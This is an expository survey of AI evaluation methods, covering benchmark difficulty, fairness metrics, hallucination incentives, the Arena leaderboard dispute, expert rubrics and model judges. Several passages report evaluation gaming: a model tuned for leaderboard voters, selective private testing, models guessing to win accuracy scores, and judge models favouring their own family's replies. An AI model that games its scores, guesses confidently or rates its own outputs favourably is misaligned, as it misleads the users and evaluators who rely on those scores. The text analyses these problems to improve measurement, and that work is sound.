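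Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, examined the mix of easy and hard questions in 25 popular benchmarks. They estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. They placed each benchmark's questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how far the questions would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. The distance was at least 0.1 in 10 of the 25 benchmarks, including MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems (0.164), and MedQA, which uses medical exam questions (0.157).

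They also proved a limit on how much an uneven mix of difficulties can distort a comparison. If the gap between two models' scores changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, changing the mix changes the gap in their overall scores by at most L times the distance between the mixes. Suppose one model's lead over another grows steadily by 50 percentage points from the easiest question to the hardest. Its overall lead on MATH-500 could then differ by up to about 8 points from its lead on a test with evenly spread difficulty, so a model leading by more than that on MATH-500 would still lead on the even test.

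Sun and colleagues default to an even spread when nobody knows where on the scale two models differ. They prove that it is the only mix that preserves a model's average advantage in the worst case. Someone choosing a model for a particular use usually knows more. If nine in ten of a bank's customers ask easy questions, the bank should give easy questions nine-tenths of the weight in the test, perhaps with a minimum standard for the hard questions that involve large sums.

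Reweighting a benchmark's questions cannot help at difficulty levels where it has none. The 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 questions, and the five widest gaps between their difficulties cover half the difficulty scale. A model could improve within one of those gaps without its score changing, no matter how many times the developers repeated the test.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

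Scoring each group separately raises the question of which scores should be equal across groups. Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.7 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, 50% of people reoffend, and in the other, 30% do.

| | Prevalence 0.5 | Prevalence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
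| All people flagged (correct flags / 0.6) | 583 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher prevalence, although precision and recall are the same in both. The group has more correct flags, so at the same precision it must also have more wrong ones, and it has fewer non-reoffenders to spread them over. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses this as an equation, where p is the prevalence:

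false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If p, the share of people who reoffend, differs between two groups, then precision, recall and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups unless the program produces no false positives or no true positives. Developers could lower the false positive rate in the first group to 20% while keeping recall at 70%, but only by raising precision there to 78%. Then 78% of the people flagged in that group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the other.

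Equal selection rates, meaning the program flags the same share of each group, conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. The share flagged in a group is p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate, where p is the group's prevalence. If two groups have the same error rates, their shares differ by the difference in prevalence multiplied by (recall − false positive rate). This is zero only if prevalence is equal or the program flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, which makes it no better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

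### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over COMPAS, an American risk score, followed this pattern. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used records from Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used the score to decide whom to release before trial. The journalists counted any score above "low" as higher risk and checked whether police arrested the person for a new offence within two years.

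| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the score by pointing to its precision. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether they will reoffend, so the company wanted a given rating to mean about the same for every defendant. It attributed the unequal error rates to the different distributions of scores in the two groups, and said these rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner".

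ProPublica answered that defendants see the matter differently. Someone who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to label them dangerous anyway, which is the false positive rate. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the judge's point of view and still be biased from the defendant's.

The two rates are easy to confuse. ProPublica at one point wrote in its reply that the program misclassified 45% of higher-risk black defendants. That figure is actually the share of black defendants not arrested again who had been rated higher risk. In ProPublica's own data, 37% of black defendants rated higher risk were not arrested again, compared with 41% of white defendants rated higher risk.

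Prevalence explains much of the gap in false positive rates, but not all, because recall also differed. If precision had been 0.61 and recall 0.62 for both groups, Chouldechova's equation would still give false positive rates of 42% and 26%.

Both sides relied on imperfect data. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the journalists had kept 998 reoffenders whose scores were too recent for a two-year follow-up, while correctly dropping people with equally recent scores who had not reoffended. Removing the 998 lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and also lowers precision. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

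The more serious problem is that the records show arrests rather than crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that if police arrest black people more readily, a fairness rule that appears to reduce accuracy may only reduce agreement with biased records. This is a good reason not to treat lower accuracy in predicting arrests as harm to public safety. But they say that reliable data on who commits crimes does not exist, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference in prevalence comes from policing.

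Chouldechova considers what a high score leads to, which helps in choosing a metric. Suppose a high score adds ten months to a sentence. Among people who will not reoffend, black defendants would then serve 2.1 months longer on average than white defendants, which is the ten months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. This difference is a strong reason to care about false positives. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help, so a high score may be a benefit. The false negative rate then matters more, because it measures the share of people who needed help but did not get it.

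Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that a reader who is given every fairness metric still has to decide whether the results are acceptable, and needs to know which metric matters most for the use in question.

### When equal lending rates do harm

A decision rule that treats two groups equally by some metric today can still leave one of them worse off later. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modeled a bank that lends to two groups with different credit scores. In the model, a borrower's score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default.

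Suppose a repaid loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and a default removes 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Suppose also that the disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. If the bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay, the group's average score changes as follows.

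| Loans made | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +7 |
| 40 | +8 |
| 60 | +3 |
| 80 | −2 |

A bank that profits only from loans with more than an 80% chance of repayment would lend to 20 of these applicants. Requiring it to lend to 40 would help the group. But if the bank lends to 80% of the other group and must lend to the disadvantaged group at the same rate, it makes so many loans to people who cannot repay that the disadvantaged group's average score falls.

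Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that lending to each group at the same rate can raise a disadvantaged group's average credit score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Equal recall, which means lending at the same rate to the people in each group who would repay, can also have any of these effects, though in some settings it avoids a decline that equal lending rates would cause. In their model, a bank that only maximises profit never causes a decline, provided that every loan it finds profitable also raises the borrower's expected score, but it may do less good than a fairness rule would. If the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, the fairness rules do harm in fewer cases.

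These results are a reason not to assume that a fairness metric helps the people it is meant for, but they don't show that equal lending rates usually do harm. The model covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. In simulations of repeated rounds, *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) found that equal lending rates at first harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off.

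Valdrighi and colleagues show that a fairer policy can be better for the bank. In their model, this happens under the Rawlsian measure if disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point would later cost it less after receiving a loan than after being refused one. But if the bank judges itself by accuracy, its results may improve because borrowers have become less creditworthy, since correctly refusing someone who cannot repay counts as a success.

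If someone can predict the effects of lending well enough, Liu, Dean and colleagues suggest optimizing directly for the group's future scores, with a limit on how much profit the bank loses. In the example, that would mean making 40 loans.

### Being right every time

The scores discussed so far count each answer separately, but many uses require a system to be right several times in a row. If a program gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting eight steps in a row right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

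Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Their benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions. They ran each question six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate three things:

- the chance that one try is right;
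- the chance that at least one of several tries is right;
- the chance that all of several tries are right.

The same answers can get very different scores depending on whether a metric measures how often a single try succeeds, whether at least one of several tries succeeds, or whether all of them do. If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, a run chosen at random is right 83% of the time. Any four of the six runs include a right answer, but four chosen at random are all right only a third of the time.

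The best five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 answers, they averaged 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries (91.2% compared with 97.8%) but by 29.4 points on consistency (63.0% compared with 92.4%).

Assuming independent errors would have been too pessimistic here. A model that gets 97.8% of single tries right would get all 16 independent tries right only about 70% of the time, but GPT-6.2 Astra achieved 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A buyer can find the consistent failures by testing each question once and send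 such cases to a person, but finding the occasional failures requires repeated tests.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so these percentages don't measure failure rates on ordinary easy tasks. Individual human testers answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, and were not asked to answer it again.

The choice of score depends on what happens after a wrong answer. A programmer who can check each attempt automatically needs only one correct attempt. A company that lets a program issue refunds without supervision needs every attempt to be right, so it has more reason to use the stricter score.

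### Harms without a common scale

Choosing a value for w in a weighted average of the grocery app's mistakes assumes that the harm of an allergic reaction can be measured in wrong pasta shapes. Hutchinson and colleagues criticise this quantifiability assumption, quoting a fairness paper that expresses the harm of detention "in units of crime prevented". Someone who is detained may lose a job or time with their children, and it is not obvious how many prevented burglaries would equal that loss. Hutchinson and colleagues expect the assumption to be worst for underrepresented groups, who may suffer different kinds of harm and are less likely to be on the team deciding what to count.

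The reply is that making a decision involves comparing these harms anyway. The formula used for biopsies implies that a court that detains everyone with a risk of rearrest above 25% treats releasing someone who will be arrested again as three times as bad as detaining someone who will not. Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio from 2.6 to more than 15, which correspond to thresholds from 28% down to about 6%. Leaving the ratio unstated gives a great deal of power to whoever sets the threshold, while writing it down at least lets other people object.

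The reply is right that somebody has to choose, but choosing doesn't require a complete scale. A team that prefers model Y to model X has shown only that it prefers one set of mistakes to another. It may have no general rate for trading allergic reactions against spoiled dinners. A minimum standard also lets a team decide without stating such a rate, although the team still has to make part of the comparison when it chooses between standards of 95% and 99%, because the stricter one may rule out a model that is better at everything else.

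Hutchinson and colleagues recommend reporting harms separately when they have no common scale, and accepting that the results may rank only some of the models. Rough agreement about the weights may then be enough to choose a model, as with the bank's fraud models. Model Z is the best of the three for any w above 13, so people can agree on it even if they can't say whether an allergic reaction is as bad as 20 ordinary mistakes or 2,000.

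## Scoring answers written by language models

Before scores can be combined, each answer needs a score. A yes or no is easy to score, but a language model may reply with several paragraphs. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether she can drink alcohol while taking a certain drug. Good replies could use different words, and a reply could be correct but hard to follow, or clear but missing a warning. Evaluators have five main ways of scoring such text.

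| Way of scoring | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Overlap with a reference text | Using the same words as whoever wrote the reference |
| Right-or-wrong marking | Giving the expected answer, and guessing if mistakes cost nothing |
| Votes between two answers | Pleasing the people who vote |
| Expert rubric | Including what the experts listed and avoiding what they penalised |
| Model judge | Matching another model's idea of a good answer |

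### Overlap with a reference text

Researchers at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of word sequences in the output that also appear in a human translation. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced if the output is shorter than the human translation.

Suppose the reference is "The patient should not take this drug with alcohol", and a system leaves out the word "not". The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also appear in the reference are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5, with a geometric mean of 0.69. The output is one word shorter than the reference, which lowers its BLEU score to 0.61 out of 1. Another system writes "Avoid alcohol while taking this medicine". This is good advice, but it scores 0 because it shares no two-word run with the reference.

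BLEU was designed to be averaged over a whole test set, where scoring errors on individual sentences partly cancel out. It suited machine translation because it was cheap and repeatable, and because translations of one sentence vary less than answers to an open question. It is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's advice is safe, because one small word can reverse the meaning with little effect on the score.

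### Why accuracy rewards guessing

For short factual questions, a grader can ignore the wording and check only whether the answer is right. SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 such questions, sorts replies into right, wrong and not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the results for two of the company's models.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
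| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why this is to be expected in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper, published in *Nature* and written mostly at OpenAI, is about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence.

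Right-or-wrong marking gives "I don't know" a score of 0 and a correct guess a score of 1. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one must be above zero, so giving that answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues trace the falsehoods themselves to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict the next word in its training text. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that the model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory implies that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training can teach it to answer "I don't know", but developers who keep whichever version has the higher accuracy will tend to reject one that does this.

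Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks to see how common this incentive is. They found the benchmarks through four leaderboards, mostly using the June 2025 versions. The ten included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench, the exception, scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" might still get only 3 or 4 for failing to help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

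Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This doesn't measure hallucination either, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence in each answer would have a calibration error of zero.

### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

The traditional remedy is to deduct marks for mistakes. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). An evaluator who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above t can set L / (1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

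L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. Net benefit weights false alarms the same way, using a treatment threshold instead of a confidence threshold.

With a penalty of L for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L on SimpleQA and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. Any penalty above about 0.04, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 4%, therefore reverses their ranking by accuracy. Ranking by accuracy suits only a user who wants an answer even when it is about 96% likely to be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues ran the test again, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. On these figures the ranking changes at a penalty of about 0.08, which makes little practical difference.

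The formula does not set t, and no single penalty suits every question, because inventing the weight limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. A model also cannot adjust its caution to a penalty it isn't shown. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the marking rules in the question, as many human exams do. A question might specify that abstaining earns 75% of the marks, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence, as a penalty of 3 does.

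They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four models and a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores without and with this check.

| | Accuracy, rules not stated | Penalty of 1, rules not stated | Accuracy, rules stated | Penalty of 1, rules stated |
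|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer using ordinary accuracy would reject the check for all four models, while one using any of the other three scores would adopt it. The penalty alone is enough to reverse the decision, since the check also raises scores in the second column, where the models didn't know the rules. The gains in the third column are less impressive than they look because they come from a different check. With no penalty there is no reason to abstain, so the researchers had the check pick the better of the two answers instead.

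Stating the rules also shows whether a model abstains because it lacks the answer or because it answers cautiously. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question included an instruction to guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. Only about 9% of its extra answers were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible. Stating the rules exposes overconfidence too. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so abstaining every time would have scored higher.

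The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy discourages one method of reducing hallucinations, but not how often developers have rejected such methods because of a leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues concede that unstated scoring rules are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering.

### When models abstain too much

A penalty for wrong answers can also reward a model that rarely answers, even though such a model is of little use. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, with an instruction to answer only when confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a program that refused every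 question would have scored zero and come fourth.

Scores have since risen sharply. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67, up from a best score of 4.8 a year earlier. It gets 79% of the questions right, so its net score implies that it gets about 12% wrong. That would still be too many for a user who needed 90% confidence. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, the same answers would score about −29, though the model might abstain more if the question stated that penalty.

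The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not right. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is about 57%, because it usually answers even when it can't do so correctly. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. In an earlier set of results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, at 1%. A buyer who looked only at this rate could choose a model that abstains from most questions and gets very few right. The shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are more informative together than any one of them is alone.

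Abstaining may also do harm, for example when someone asks whether chest pain needs an ambulance. If an abstention loses A points, answering is worthwhile when p is above (L − A) / (1 + L). If a wrong answer loses 3 points (L = 3), the threshold is 75% when an abstention loses nothing and 50% when it loses 1 point.

### Turning votes into a ranking

Many requests, such as one for a wedding speech, have no single right answer to check a reply against. Evaluators can instead show people two replies and ask which is better. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie.

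Counting each model's wins would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single strength, R. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their comparisons. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 76% of the time, even if no voter has compared the two.

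This works only if the votes are a fair sample, chains of comparisons connect all the models, and preferences are consistent enough for one ranking to describe them. The ranking also averages over everyone who votes. If programmers prefer model A and everyone else prefers model B, the winner depends on how many programmers vote. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, only 5.5% of the prompts count as expert-level. The site has separate rankings for these prompts and for fields such as medicine, which may be more useful to a hospital than the overall ranking.

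### Length, style and position

Voters can see a reply's style at once, but checking its facts takes work. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It says voters favour replies that look impressive, with bold text, bullet points and emojis. The company has an interest in finding fault with free votes, and careful people can disagree about which of two wedding speeches is better, so its examples of voters choosing false answers are more worrying than the percentage.

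The release of Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 showed how a developer could exploit these tastes. The version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement from the site reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). The model that the public could download was different. Developers can also train directly on users' approval, as OpenAI partly did with a GPT-4o update in 2025.

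The site's operators try to separate style from substance by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for a feature such as the difference in length between two replies. If longer replies tend to win regardless of which models wrote them, the added term accounts for that advantage. In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct two other biases in one type of vote. Voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

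The correction for position is uncontroversial, because being on the left does not make a reply better. Correcting for length is less straightforward. A longer reply may be padded, or it may contain a warning that the shorter one lacks, and a formula that subtracts the average effect of length does not distinguish between the two. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it stopped applying its usual style correction to the web-search votes while it investigated. Whoever applies such a correction has to decide which features count as mere style, and the answer may vary with the use.

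### The dispute over private testing

The most detailed criticism of the leaderboard came from Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They examined about two million votes and 243 models, and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

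If a company enters several identical models, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will on average be too high. With 27 identical models and a standard error of 10 points on each score, the highest score would be about 20 points above the models' true strength. Singh and colleagues showed the effect on a small scale by secretly entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

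LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The critics' paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that this result depends on how much the simulated versions differed, which it says the critics chose arbitrarily. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. It adds that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped.

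The operators are probably right that the effect is small, since 11 points would raise a model's chance of beating an equal from 50% to only about 52%. But the criticism holds even if the margins of error overlap, because a company that publishes the highest of several scores benefits from luck. New votes will eventually correct for luck, but not for the choice among versions that really differ, which favours whichever one suits the site's voters best. LMArena regards this choice as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, and it does benefit users whose tastes and requests resemble those of the voters.

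Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 30%. To test whether this data helps, they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. Its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a model as its judge and collects no human votes. The experiment therefore suggests that companies can train models to suit the preferences of the site's voters, but it does not measure how far this would move those models up the real leaderboard.

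Some of the rules have changed. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested before its release has its score marked "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, and the site keeps a public list of retired models. Companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately. The critics had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Willison argues that hiding the other versions' scores encourages companies to game the system and makes it harder for the public to see how well they are building useful models.

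### Expert rubrics

A rubric lists in advance what a good reply should contain and how many points each item is worth, whereas a vote records which reply somebody preferred but not why. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, most of them written by models. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

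Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive points available. A negative total counts as 0. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinician asking about a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding after treatment.

| Criterion | Points | Did the reply meet it? |
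|---|---|---|
| Says to call for emergency help in the first sentence or two | +10 | No |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the reply scores 0. If it had begun by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68.

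However, points for other content can make up for a dangerous omission. If the rubric had contained another 50 points for useful details and the reply had included them all, it would have scored 47/75, or 0.63, without telling the clinician to get help. Other benchmarks prevent this with minimum standards. PhysicianBench, which tests agents on patient records, counts a case as successful only if the agent passes every checkpoint, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work in which a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric.

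The weights are also hard to check. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians assigned points without a transparent reason for ranking one item above another. *GAPS* instead derives its criteria from medical guidelines. This gives each criterion a source, but a guideline may not specify how many points an answer should lose for omitting a dose compared with omitting advice to call for help.

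Rubrics can also encourage long replies. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI summaries with 41,180 HealthBench criteria, 70% of which described content to include, so a longer reply had more chances to earn points. HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 questions from clinicians, adjusts its scores for length.

### How far physicians agree

A rubric makes marking more consistent only if different people would agree on which criteria a reply meets. To test this, OpenAI had physicians mark 29,511 replies. The usual measure of agreement here is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Perfect agreement gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. GPT-4.1, the model that marks HealthBench, scored 0.709 against the physicians. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes this as close to the physicians' agreement with one another.

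This is good news about the model, but it also means that physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that exactly two physicians marked 94.1% of the cases, so most disagreements can't be settled by majority. The physicians also marked only the 34 criteria that many conversations share. About 85% of the criteria used in *Does the Citation Matter?* were written for a single conversation, and the agreement figure doesn't directly measure agreement on those.

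Agreement was no better in a separate study of cancer cases, *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*. The agreement score was 0.625 among physicians on 411 criteria, and 0.601 between the physicians and a model marker.

Specific criteria still seem better than general impressions. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, five clinicians gave overall ratings to models' answers, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.109 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared the two approaches and found that items written for a specific case ranked systems more consistently across repeated consultations than several of the broad ratings did.

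*ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a vaguely worded criterion, such as "does not overstate certainty", leaves the marker to decide how much certainty is too much. A team can find such criteria by having two experts mark the same replies separately. It can then rewrite the criteria on which the experts differ.

### Models as judges

Paying physicians to mark every reply would be slow and expensive, so most evaluators give the rubric to another language model. A model can also replace human voters in choosing the better of two replies. The standard evidence is a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which strong models agreed with people's preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that people agreed with each other about as often.

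That figure doesn't hold for every task. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental hygiene chatbot, reports that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. It cites a case where two small models gave almost the same marks every time but matched a human panel poorly. In another, several small models from different developers together came closer to human ratings than one large model did.

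Researchers measure a judge's biases by giving it pairs of replies that should tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) defines the bias as the share of pairs in which the judge picks the reply it is suspected of favoring minus the share in which it picks the other. The suspected favorite may come first, be longer, use more formatting or come from the judge's own model family. A judge that picked the longer reply in 60% of pairs, picked the shorter in 20% and called the rest ties would have a length bias of 0.4.

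These biases persist in recent models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. Swapping the order of two replies changed some judges' verdicts much more than others'. Lengthening a reply without changing its meaning had an even larger effect, and judges tended to give their own replies higher scores.

Swapping the order of the two replies and averaging the verdicts largely removes the effect of position. Favouritism is harder to measure, because a strong model's replies may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that avoid this difficulty by using tasks whose answers a program can check, so researchers can see when a judge prefers a wrong reply from its own model family. The problem grows when a model also writes the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports an experiment with ProfBench, a benchmark of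 professional tasks, in which rubrics written by the scoring model inflated its estimates of quality in a way that human rubrics did not.

A high rate of agreement with experts can mislead when most replies meet the criteria, just as high accuracy can when fraud is rare. If replies meet 90% of the criteria in a rubric, a judge that marks every criterion as met agrees with the experts 90% of the time, though its macro-F1 is only 0.47. A judge can also rank replies much as people do but score them all too harshly, as some models do with essays. This harshness matters little when choosing between two chatbots, but it could cause a good one to fail a fixed standard.

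*PromptOps* (2026) argues that a judge model's agreement with people should be compared with how well people agree with each other on the same task. A team can have experts mark a sample of replies and test several judges against their marks. Jackson and colleagues did this for AA-Omniscience and chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash over GPT-5 and two others because its marks were closer to those given by hand. After choosing a judge, a team can have a person check the replies where the judge's marks are least certain.

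Adding more judges doesn't replace this step. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on chatbots that remember past conversations, treats agreement between model judges only as evidence that they are consistent. Two judges may agree because both favour long replies. Even a judge that matches the experts perfectly can't show whether the patient understood the warning about alcohol. Finding that out takes a trial with real users.

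## Improving a system against its metric

Developers keep whichever version of a system scores higher, so a fault in the metric can affect the system each time they choose between versions. Machine learning has still made much of its progress this way, and a narrow, shared metric has advantages.

### The case for a shared metric

DARPA, the American defence research agency, was one of the main funders of early AI research and had to decide which of its researchers' promises to believe. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA responded to years of such disappointments by adopting the common task framework in the late 1980s. Researchers got a concrete problem and public data for building models, and their models then had to perform on held-back data.

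The statistician David Donoho credits this arrangement with much of the field's success. In *50 Years of Data Science*, he describes the competitors' common task as training a prediction rule that scores well. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* recounts his argument that machine translation, fingerprint unlocking and voice recognition on phones all came from decades of work in this style. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he attributes the recent speed of AI research to the combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges, which lets one group reproduce and build on another's work with almost no effort.

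A shared metric makes claims comparable because every system answers the same questions and is scored by the same rule. Claims are also quick to check, since a program can mark thousands of answers in minutes, and the results are hard to dismiss. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and people who thought neural networks were a dead end could no longer win the argument through reputation or eloquence.

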